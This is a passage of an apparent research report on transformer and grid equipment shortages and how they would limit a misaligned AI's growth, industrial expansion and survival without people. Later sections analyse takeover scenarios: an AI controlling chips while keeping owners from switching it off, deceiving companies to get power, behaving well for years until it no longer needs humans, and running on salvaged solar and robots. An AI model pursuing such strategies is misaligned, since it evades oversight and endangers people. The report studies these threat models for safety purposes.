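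Mobile substations and temporary transformers help most when the loss is small. A trailer-mounted unit can often supply a town or a hospital, but it would take a great many to replace one of the largest transformers. Spares from the reserve programmes can cover larger losses if they match the transformers that were lost. Rationing works at any scale as long as some supply is left, which is why it became Ukraine's main response when repairs and imports fell short.

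These measures work badly when an area has lost every strong connection, when fighting keeps crews away, or when so many places need help that crews and spares run out. Then the lead time for new equipment could determine how long some people go without normal power.

### The worst case rests on models

Ukraine is the only case in the table in which dozens of large transformers were lost, but another country that suddenly lost as many might fare better or worse. Ukraine's grid had spare capacity because demand had fallen sharply after the invasion. The losses came in waves, so crews and donors could respond between them, and the countries supplying the equipment still had power. But Russia also attacked the same sites repeatedly, which made recovery harder than it would be after a single event.

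Estimates for a larger disaster have to come from models. A typical model removes equipment from a simulated grid, calculates which other parts overload or disconnect, and estimates how long repairs would take. Engineers can check the electrical results against past blackouts, but they have far less evidence for the repair times because no country has had to replace a large share of its transformers at once. In 2014 the American press reported a federal analysis in which the loss of a small number of important substations caused a national blackout that could last many months. The government did not publish its full assumptions, so outsiders can't check how it treated spares, repairs and rationing.

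Those assumptions can change the answer a great deal. In the earlier example of a disaster that destroyed 30 transformers, the shared pool left about 22 sites without a spare. Suppose the disaster had damaged the transformers rather than destroyed them, and crews could repair half of those 22 within a few months. Eleven sites would then need new ones. If operators could get power to half of those sites by other routes, five or six would have a shortage until new equipment arrived, compared with 22 in a model that left out repair and rerouting.

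Models can also underestimate how long recovery would take. A long blackout over a wide area would interrupt fuel deliveries, water, payments and telephones, all of which repair crews need. Spain and Portugal had trouble with communications within hours of losing power. If such problems slowed repairs everywhere, the shortages would last longer than a count of transformers and spares implies. A very long regional blackout is possible, but nobody can estimate its likely length with much confidence.

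### Data centres that drop off the grid

Data centres depend on the grid, but they have also begun to disturb it. They often switch to backup power after a fault that the grid has already cleared, and if enough sites switch at once, voltage and frequency rise across a region.

The largest such event was in Northern Virginia in July 2026. According to the sequence PJM published with Dominion, the local utility, a mechanical failure put a transmission line out of service at 7:56 am on 22 July, and 2,970 MW of data centre demand disconnected. The resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, almost 4 per cent of the demand on PJM's system. Operators reduced generation and rebalanced the system within nine minutes, under the 30-minute limit, and the grid had no serious reliability problem.

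Earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, were less than half as large, at about 1,500 MW each. After the first, NERC warned planners in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* to expect such large losses even when the grid clears a fault normally. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reports that NERC's investigation found the data centres' own equipment had caused the whole loss. Most of the lost demand stayed off the grid for hours. Across the United States, two events in 2025 exceeded 1,000 MW and many more exceeded 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

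On 4 May 2026, before the largest event, NERC issued its highest level of alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven actions, including collecting better data on how data centres respond to disturbances, studying what would happen if many disconnected together, testing new sites before they open, and setting up direct communication with data centre operators. An earlier, lower-level alert had found that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for data centres. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the matter is urgent because changes in demand take seconds, leaving grid operators little or no time to react.

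Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions it calls for. Data centres were not subject to NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for them by the end of 2026. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through minor disturbances to follow in 2027.

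Savalia thinks data centre companies should coordinate their protective systems with the grid before regulators force them to. He concedes that some existing equipment cannot stay connected through a disturbance and that some changes would take years. None of these events has caused a wide blackout or destroyed large equipment, but they are growing with the data centres, and a grid under strain would be less able to absorb the next one.

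## How far scarce equipment slows an AI's growth

The data centres that disconnected in Northern Virginia in July 2026 had been drawing about 4,000 MW through existing transformers and switchgear. An AI system running in data centres like these does not need new equipment until it needs more power than they can supply.

### Computing power that is already connected

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a data centre uses about 12 kilowatts for each server with eight AI chips, so a 100 MW site can run about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has a similar ratio. The research group Epoch AI reports that the site has about 1,100 MW of power and the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 64,000 per 100 MW.

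Epoch AI also estimates that running every AI chip the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30,000 MW. It multiplies each chip's maximum power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Some of those chips may not have been installed yet, so the total for chips in use was probably a little lower. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year, which would put the total for AI at 50,000 to 60,000 MW now.

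A misaligned AI that gained control of just 1 per cent of the 2025 total would have 300 MW and about 200,000 chips, and wouldn't have to wait for new electrical equipment. Binder offers a very rough way to estimate how many workers this could replace. If a thousand trillion operations a second are enough to match a human brain, one eight-chip server could replace about 130 full-time workers, and 300 MW could replace about three million. Plausible estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude, so the number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. The AI would still have to keep the owners from noticing and switching the servers off, but transformer shortages wouldn't help the owners do that.

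### More work from the same power

An AI with a fixed supply of electricity can still do more if it uses the electricity better:

useful AI work = power × work per unit of energy

The second factor, work per unit of energy, has been growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Software improves faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which imply that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. If the hardware and software gains multiply, work per unit of energy grows about 4.2-fold each year.

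A more direct measurement gives a lower rate. The investor Tunguz reports in *Intelligence per Watt* that the useful output per watt of AI models on local computers rose by a factor of 5.3 between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.3 times a year. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The table shows what each rate would mean for an AI whose power supply never grew.

| Source of the gain | Growth per year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
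|---|---|---|---|
| New chips only | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Chips and models, measured on local computers | 2.3 times | 5 times | 28 times |
| Software only, on the same chips | 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| New chips and software together | 4.2 times | 18 times | about 310 times |

Efficiency gains of 2.3 to 3 times a year double the work a site can do with the same power every eight to ten months. While these rates last, a four-year wait for the transformers needed to double the site's power is therefore a fairly small handicap.

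The gains from better software may not last. The software estimates measure how much less computing a new model needs to match an older one, and a model that matches last year's with a third of the computing isn't necessarily three times as useful on harder problems. Finding better methods also takes computing. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments as on the final training of a model. An AI with a fixed supply of electricity would have to divide it between research and its other goals, which might slow the research.

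Hardware gains have clearer limits. Some have come from using fewer bits for each number in a calculation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a chip's peak speed usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls, and that 8-bit numbers are now in wide use. Three more halvings would leave a single bit, and accuracy would suffer well before that. Savings elsewhere in the data centre are limited too, because the main processors already take about 40 per cent of its power. A site that used no power for anything else would gain a factor of 2.5 at most.

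To expand its hardware, an AI would also need new chips. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) found that supplies of advanced chips had tightened along with those of turbines and transformers. The newest racks draw so much power in so little space that an older building may need new cooling and low-voltage equipment to hold them. Without more chips, an AI could grow only by improving its software.

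### Ways round the queue

An AI that needed more power, or a company it directed or deceived, could try to avoid the usual wait, most simply by paying more. At Binder's price of $425,000 per server, including a share of the building, a 100 MW site costs about $3.5 billion. Its four main transformers would cost $40 million, about 1 per cent of that total, even at $10 million each, the top of the range that Grid Assurance expected to pay.

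Leaving the chips idle would cost far more than the transformers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the performance a dollar buys rises by 49 per cent a year, so a buyer who waited a year could get the same performance for a third less. An owner whose $2.3 billion of servers sat idle for that year would lose about $750 million. Paying ten times the normal price for transformers would save the owner money if it avoided that delay. Even with priority, delivery would take most of a year.

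A developer can also look for a site that already has power. Ordinary data centres, bitcoin mines and closed factories have transformers and switchgear that can serve AI chips once the building has suitable cooling. The stock of ordinary data centres is large. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner of 104,000 MW of power demand from all data centres in 2025, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for AI alone.

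Grids have spare capacity too, except at the few times of year when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76,000 MW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent at those times. For one site, that equals shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. Training runs could pause for this and restart from a saved copy. Cutting consumption at peak times reduces the need for new power stations and lines, but each new site still needs transformers and switchgear to connect.

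#### Generating power on site

A data centre that generates its own power may not need a large power transformer. Many generators produce electricity at 11,000 to 15,000 volts, the same range that large data centres use for internal distribution, so the site needs only the small transformers beside the servers. It still needs switchgear, which had an average lead time of 44 weeks in 2025.

Heavy-duty gas turbines have the longest queues, but a larger number of smaller machines can do the same job. These include aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from aircraft engines, and piston engines, which makers already build in quantity for ships and standby power. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026, more than the 52 heavy-duty units it sold, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. The smaller machines usually burn more gas per unit of electricity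 than the best large power stations, but this matters little to an owner whose main expense is chips.

The best-known case is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought 140 MW online in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. By the calculation above, 140 MW runs about 93,000 chips. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose in nearby neighbourhoods. Colossus 1 also occupied an existing factory building, so four months is close to the fastest anyone has managed, rather than typical.

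Many other developers have found on-site gas harder. The IEA tracked their projects using satellite images and found many still at an early stage. An AI data centre's demand can rise or fall sharply within seconds, faster than a gas plant can easily adjust its output, so most sites also need batteries.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without a turbine. They come as small modules that a crew can install quickly. Bloom Energy, the main American maker, said in July 2025 that it could power an entire data centre for the software company Oracle within 90 days. The modules produce direct current, so they need converters as well as switchgear. A buyer who wanted thousands of megawatts would soon face a queue for fuel cells too, since Bloom was aiming to make only 2,000 MW of them a year by the end of 2026.

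Solar power needs no fuel deliveries, but it takes a lot of equipment. A 100 MW site uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. If the panels produce the equivalent of six hours at full power each day, the site needs 400 MW of them. It also needs about 1,600 MWh of batteries to cover the 16 hours or so a day when the panels produce too little, and more for cloudy days. The converters for the panels and batteries are part of the shortage that Yao and Dvorkin forecast.

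#### Used equipment and other countries

A used transformer can arrive in weeks, but good matches are rare, so buying used helps with an occasional site more than with a large building programme. Building abroad gives a wider choice of suppliers, because some foreign manufacturers have spare capacity and American rules on foreign equipment don't apply there. Chips may be harder to get to a foreign site than transformers, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries.

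Solid-state transformers, which change voltage with electronics and a much smaller magnetic core, could eventually relieve the shortage. GE Vernova is developing early prototypes with large data centre companies and expects its first orders in 2027, so the technology will add little supply before the late 2020s.

| Route | New large transformer | Other equipment needed | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
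| Use a site that has power | No | Perhaps chips and cooling | None for power |
| Pay for priority | Yes | Switchgear | About a year |
| Buy a used transformer | A matching used one | Switchgear | Weeks, if a match exists |
| Small gas turbines or engines | Often not | Small transformers, switchgear, batteries | 4 months at the fastest |
| Fuel cells | Often not | Converters, switchgear | 3 months promised for one site |
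| Solar with batteries | Often not | Converters, switchgear, small transformers | Often more than a year at this size |
| Build abroad | Usually | Switchgear | 12 to 14 months from makers with spare capacity |

Large companies already use several of these methods, and the industry's growth suggests that they work. Epoch AI finds that developers can build a 1,000 MW data centre in about two years, less than the 128-week average wait for a power transformer in 2025. The record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies can also link several sites by fibre-optic cable and train a model across them, so a very large AI does not need one very large site.

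These figures come from successful projects at very wealthy companies. Gartner still calls the availability of power a binding constraint on AI, and the industry would presumably have grown faster without shortages. But a company that can finance hundreds of megawatts can usually get them in one or two years, and sometimes in months.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

All of this growth relies on people to build the equipment. An AI that controlled capable robots could in principle build the factories as well. The limit would then be how fast machines can make more machines. Binder has tried to calculate this from records of what American industries buy, and summarised the work in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder thinks such an AI could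 also operate robots, but that current systems are not close to being AGI.

#### The method

The US government publishes input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A steelmaker buys ore and electricity, for example, and a machine maker buys steel. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors, and adds data on how much equipment each sector owns and how fast it wears out. He then assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Output has to satisfy this equation:

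x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each sector. Ax is what the sectors use up in production, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The fastest steady growth the economy can sustain is the highest g for which the equation balances and every sector's output is positive. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this approach in the 1930s.

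Suppose an economy makes only one product, and machines worth $1 produce $1 of goods a year. If production uses up 30 cents of those goods and repairs take 10 cents, 60 cents is left for new machines. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 1.2 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.6).

The result for the real economy is almost the same. With free labour and factories running their present hours, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 and a doubling time of 1.1 years. The table shows how these figures change as he adds complications one at a time. "Emergency hours" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with breaks for maintenance.

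| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time, present hours | Doubling time, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and equipment delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

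Robots make little difference because they would be cheap compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes that a robot working day and night costs $30,000, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time under emergency hours rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Tables for other rich countries give broadly similar results, averaging 1.3 years.

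The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that industries can change their methods. A robot economy needs no offices, for example, and could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months, but several of the adjustments are rough guesses, some of them supplied by an AI model.

#### The effect of delays

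Delays slow growth because they tie up materials in unfinished buildings and machines, which produce nothing. Average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures lengthen the doubling time under emergency hours by about two months. If equipment takes six months and structures take two years, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.5 years.

The waits for transformers are much longer than that. Binder also gives a simplified, one-product version of the problem, which makes it possible to try more extreme values. If r is the growth rate without delays and τ is the delay in years, the actual rate g satisfies:

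g = r × e^(−gτ)

With r at 0.79, the results are as follows.

| Delay on all new capital | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 2.5 years | 0.34 | 2.0 years |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years |

In the last row, every machine and building takes as long to arrive as the slowest transformers do today, but the automated economy still doubles about every two and a half years. A long delay slows growth without stopping it, as long as the economy can start new projects while it waits for the old ones.

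#### The first doubling of electricity

Today's economy could not start growing at these rates, because it produces too little machinery and construction. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery accounts for 17 per cent of output, compared with about 1 per cent now, and construction for nearly 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to this mix, using a coarser table of 71 sectors to keep the calculation manageable. A computer program searches for the fastest path on which no sector exceeds its capacity and people's consumption does not fall.

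In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities take the longest of the important sectors, because they start large and need a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size. Utilities double in 2.4 years with emergency hours and no construction delays, or in about four years with realistic delays. A second doubling takes roughly two more years, because by then the economy has most of the factories it needs.

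The results depend on how much the economy reinvests and how long construction takes:

| Share of output invested | Average delay | First doubling of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | None | 2.6 years |
| Up to 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years |
| Up to 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years |
| Up to 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years |

The first doubling comes about four years after AI and robots can do all the work, so in about 2044 if they reach that point in 2040. Binder warns that investors might be slow to begin and that the first automated building projects might take longer than later ones. But the economy may already have shifted towards making robots and machinery by then, which would save time.

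### Why the model cannot show a transformer shortage

Binder's calculation of delays excludes the time an order spends waiting in the queue. In an appendix to the third part, he says that multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers reflect the length of the queue, not the time needed to build the machines, so he gives power transformers a delay of three months. Excluding the queue is reasonable for steady growth, since transformer factories would be expanding at the same rate as their customers. But three months is short for a large custom-built unit. American factories needed 5 to 12 months from order to delivery in 2010, when queues were short.

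The omission matters more in the first few years, when the factories don't yet exist. The 71-sector model does limit each sector to its installed capacity, but the government tables behind it put transformers and switchgear in the same sector as household appliances, lighting and batteries. A plant that makes washing machines therefore counts as capacity for making transformers. A real appliance factory has no vacuum ovens large enough for a transformer, no high-voltage test hall and no core steel. The 398-sector tables list transformers separately, but Binder uses those for the steady-growth result, where industry has already changed its mix.

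The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity. At Yao and Dvorkin's ratio of 5.67 GVA of transformers per gigawatt, doubling that capacity in four years would take roughly 7,400 GVA of transformers, or 1,840 GVA a year. That is almost three times the 632 GVA they expect the country to be able to install in 2030, and it doesn't include replacements for old units.

The true requirement would probably be lower. Power stations now run well below full capacity on average, so some of the extra electricity could come from existing ones. An automated economy would also put many factories close to generators, where power passes through fewer transformers than on its way to a house. Even if each gigawatt needed half as many transformers, the factories that make them would have to expand to 50% above the 2030 forecast within a few years, and the mills that supply their steel would have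 to expand too.

In Binder's table, raising the average delay from six months to a year adds 1.5 years to the first doubling of utilities. Siemens Energy's transformer plant in North Carolina will have taken about three years from announcement to production. If the first automated plants took even half that, a delay of one to three years beyond Binder's four years would be plausible. It could be shorter, because robots could work on the plants day and night and because the model applies the longer delay to every industry, though it may apply only to electrical equipment.

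### Forethought's estimate and the sceptics

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, arrives at a similar growth rate by simpler means in *The Industrial Explosion*, which describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers through phones or wearable devices, and better management and instruction might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines assemble products at close to the limits physics allows.

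The first stage bears most directly on transformers because it needs no robots. An AI could train new winders, find flaws in a winding before it went into the oven, and schedule parts so that late bushings never delayed a transformer. If the workforce's skill limits output, this could help a lot, but the drying ovens would then become the limit.

For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would initially double in around a year. One of its two methods starts from American manufacturing, which uses about two dollars of physical capital to produce a dollar of value a year. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought shortens because AI would run factories better and for longer hours. The other method compares a robot's price with the value of its work. It gives a doubling time of five months, or one to two years after allowing for the cost of building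 new factories quickly.

The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the first method, and both calculations use American data on how much capital it takes to produce a given output. Neither calculation shows that a particular scarce input, such as core steel, could expand as fast as everything else. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, though Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years during their fastest growth.

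Forethought also expects industrial growth to start later and proceed more slowly than improvements in AI software. A company can run millions of copies of a new model almost immediately, but building millions of robots would take years. Scarce electrical equipment would widen this gap. A misaligned AI might therefore be extremely capable for some years before it had much physical industry of its own.

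Some doubt that the fast rates would ever occur. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* expects AI to speed up science and technology a great deal, but its growth forecast differs by orders of magnitude from those of the economists it criticises. A forum post introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder by Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, makes a narrower objection. It accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but says they show "very little about its likelihood".

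Binder calculates the fastest growth that existing machinery allows, as if one planner could direct every factory towards it. Actual growth would be slower because investors would make mistakes, governments would restrict some projects, and a shortage of one essential part could leave other equipment idle. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. They found most of the arguments indecisive but thought that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

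Binder replies that a few tasks which machines cannot do would hold growth back less than people suppose. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This argument works for labour but helps much less with equipment, because former office workers can learn to wind coils but cannot replace the ovens that dry them. The shortage of electrical equipment is partly a shortage of skilled people, which Binder's argument covers, and partly a shortage of plant and materials, which only new construction can relieve.

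### How long the delay would be

The evidence does not suggest that equipment shortages would delay an AI that can achieve its aims with computing power already connected to the grid. Such an AI might rely on persuasion, hacking or research, and its output could rise several times over as software improved. This kind of AI is also the most likely to exist first, because it needs no robots.

An AI that needed another few hundred megawatts would probably wait between four months and two years if it had money and people willing to act for it. The wait could reach four years if it had to join the ordinary queue for the largest transformers and had no other source of power. People would do the building throughout, so they would have chances to notice what the project was for.

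Equipment shortages would delay an AI most if it needed an industrial economy of its own. Doubling the electricity supply would take about four years on Binder's assumptions. A realistic allowance for transformers and switchgear raises that to perhaps five to seven years, so scarce equipment adds one to three years. These estimates start from when robots can do the physical work, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when that will be.

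## How long AI systems could keep their power without people

People still do most of the physical work that keeps data centres supplied with electricity. An AI that killed those people, or lost their cooperation, would have to rely on what its machines could do unattended. How long it lasted would depend on whether only people can make and maintain the electrical equipment, which is premise 4 of the case for a strong limit.

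### Why killing everyone could be suicide for an AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looked at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI which did this in today's world would probably doom itself too. The argument has five steps:

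1. An AI that seeks power over the world has long-term goals, and it has to survive to pursue them.
2. It runs on chips, which need electricity all the time and replacement every five to seven years.
3. People run the power stations, mend the grid and make the chips. Much of their knowledge exists only in their heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.
4. An AI could not be confident of doing all this work until it had tried.
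5. If it killed everyone before trying, it would be gambling its future on untested skills.

Good robot hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, because most people have good hands and still need years to learn a skilled trade.

The AI could first practise operating without people, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because a chip factory or a private electricity grid is harder to hide than an intention. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to carry on, though it would need the cooperation of many people in different countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seek power. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide remains possible, as it is among humans.

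The claim about practice is the weakest part of this argument. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work. If she is right, the owners of a misaligned AI would openly give it all the practice it needed, because doing so was profitable, and nobody would see this as a warning.

A capable AI could also understand AI Impacts' argument and wait, perhaps behaving well for years, until it no longer needed people. One reader complained under the post that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. On this reading, the argument helps predict when an AI might turn on people but gives little assurance that it never will.

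An AI would also have no practical reason to keep people once it could manage without them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people would only slow down a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, even when it was building a power plant. It gives the example of chess, where a person and an AI together now play worse than the AI alone. But chess requires no physical work, so it is little evidence about whether an AI would need people during the years when robots still can't repair a power line.

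The argument also assumes a competent AI. A reckless one might kill a great many people and then run out of electricity because nobody was left to make repairs.

### What would fail first

If people everywhere stopped work at once and no AI had prepared for it, the first power failures would come from fuel shortages and unattended controls.

When the grid fails, a data centre's UPS batteries usually last a few minutes. Operators commonly store enough diesel to run the standby generators for one to three days. A diesel generator burns roughly 270 litres for each megawatt-hour, so each 2.5 MW unit in the Argonne design would use about 675 litres an hour at full load. The forty units of a 100 MW site would use nearly 650,000 litres a day, which would take about 20 road tankers to deliver. Without drivers to bring more diesel, the site would stop when its tanks were empty.

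Without people, the grid might last about a day. Una, an engineer with long experience of control rooms, estimated how long each kind of North American power station would run unattended in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a serious answer to a joke question in the newspaper column The Straight Dope. Una expected coal stations to shut down first, many of them within 12 to 18 hours. Their bunkers hold 8 to 24 hours of coal, bulldozers have to push more onto the conveyor, and an operator has to respond to a serious alarm every one to three hours.

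Gas turbines need less attention, and Una had worked at a plant that ran almost unattended for three days at a time. But the pipelines that feed them would probably hold pressure for only one to three days. Nuclear stations might run for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric stations for days or weeks. Many of these plants would fail sooner because the rest of the grid had collapsed. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours.

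That estimate is rough, and it dates from when coal supplied half of American electricity. Gas has since replaced much of the coal, but gas plants could not run for long if the pipelines lost pressure within three days. An AI that could operate the grid's controls would make more difference than the change in fuel. It could respond to alarms, cut off customers to match a falling supply, and separate areas that still had power from those that had lost it. Human operators had to do some of this in Texas in February 2021. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) recounts that a winter storm raised demand and disabled power stations that were not properly protected against freezing. An AI could cut off customers as the operators did, but it could not thaw a frozen pipe without some means of doing physical work.

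Communications would fail over a similar period. According to *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, landline phones stop at once or within hours, mobile networks fail soon afterwards, and internal government networks may last a few days on backup power. An AI running at several sites could lose the connections between them, as well as contact with any people it was trying to direct.

Sites that kept their power through the first week would face slower problems. Filters clog, pumps leak, and trees grow into power lines, as they did in Ohio before the 2003 blackout. Any of these could stop a data centre within weeks or months if no one fixed it.

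The table lists these durations beside equipment lifetimes. Battery and diesel times start when the grid fails, power station times start when people stop working, and equipment lifetimes start when the equipment is new.

| What runs out | Roughly when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UPS batteries | Minutes | Usual design |
| Coal-fired stations | 12 to 18 hours | Una |
| Most of the North American grid | Within 24 hours | Una |
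| Diesel for standby generators | 1 to 3 days | Usual practice |
| Pressure in gas pipelines | 1 to 3 days | Una |
| Nuclear stations | A few days to a week | Una |
| Hydroelectric stations | Days or weeks | Una |
| AI chips | 5 to 7 years | AI Impacts |
| Data centre UPS units | Median of about 9 years | Yao and Dvorkin |
| Converters for solar panels | Median of 15 to 24 years | Yao and Dvorkin |
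| Transformers | Median of 39 to 46 years | Yao and Dvorkin |

A typical transformer would last more than 5,000 times as long as a three-day supply of diesel. In a sudden stoppage, labour and fuel run out long before heavy equipment wears out, so a four-year wait for a new transformer would hardly matter to an AI that had lost power in the first week.

Preparation would greatly change the early rows. Una also considered a slower disaster, in which some operators stayed at work and had time to plan. They could cut off whole districts to save power and split the grid into islands so that one failure didn't bring down the rest. Coal stations typically held 45 to 60 days of fuel, which they could stretch to six months or more by reducing output. Nuclear stations could run for perhaps a year before refuelling, and hydroelectric stations could run until an essential part wore out. An AI that kept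 even some power workers working would gain months.

### Wear and spare parts

A data centre with its own dam or solar panels does not run out of fuel, so its life depends on how fast its parts fail. Suppose that power reaches the chips through ten devices in series, meaning that the loss of any one cuts the supply, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If failures are independent and nobody makes repairs, the chance that all ten still work after *t* years is:

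P = 0.99^(10 × t)

By this calculation, a site can have a 10 per cent chance of losing power within one year and a 39 per cent chance within five, even if its equipment is reliable.

Duplicate equipment helps a lot. If each device has a backup that can take over automatically, the site loses power only when both devices in a pair have failed.

| Years without repair | Ten single devices | Ten duplicated devices |
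|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The second column is optimistic, because a flood or a fire can destroy both copies at once. A robot that could replace a failed part would help more than any number of duplicates, as long as it had spare parts to install.

Failure rates differ between devices and change with age. The lifetime curves that Yao and Dvorkin use give a new transformer at least a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a solar converter 88 to 98 per cent, and a data centre's UPS only 35 per cent. Estimates for old transformers are much less certain. One that is already 38 years old, about the American average, has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another five years on the optimistic curve but only 43 per cent on the pessimistic one. Its chance of lasting another ten years is 57 per cent on the optimistic curve and 7 per cent on the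 pessimistic one. These curves come from equipment that people maintain. Without maintenance, oil leaks and broken cooling fans would shorten a transformer's life, although a lightly loaded one runs cooler and ages more slowly.

Chip failures are less of a problem than the chips' short lifetime suggests, because owners replace many working chips with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity. Chips also work in parallel, so a site that loses a tenth of them can usually keep the rest running. If 5 per cent failed each year, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years. An AI running on them would lose capacity gradually and might make up some of the loss with better software.

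### Could a small remnant rebuild?

The collapse of the grid would not directly affect an AI that did not draw power from it. People who debate AI risk have explored this with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies, but one AI with the ability of a great scientist survives on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each working chip runs another copy of the AI. When one robot breaks, the other repairs it or builds a replacement from scrap. Solar panels can last for 30 years, so the AI has decades to learn how to make new parts.

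Without people, the grid would probably collapse within days, and generators would probably break down within weeks or months. This is the usual objection to the idea that an AI could keep its power, and it would shut down an AI in an ordinary data centre for good. The objection doesn't cover an AI with its own solar panels. Such an AI might be able to rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

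The AI could find enough power fairly easily. A data centre chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, or 36 kilowatt-hours a day. With the equivalent of six hours of full sun a day, supplying that takes 6 kilowatts of panels, about as many as fit on a house roof, and about 24 kilowatt-hours of batteries. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, so the AI would need to do some rewiring. A competent electrician could do this with common parts, and perhaps a robot could too.

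The other assumptions are harder to accept. Today's leading models need many chips to run, and one eight-chip server would need about 48 kilowatts of solar panels. Future AI may need much less, but nobody knows whether a single chip will ever be able to run a model that capable. The robots would also have to be far better at repair than today's, and they would need motors, bearings and batteries that now come from factories around the world. They could salvage these parts for years, but not indefinitely.

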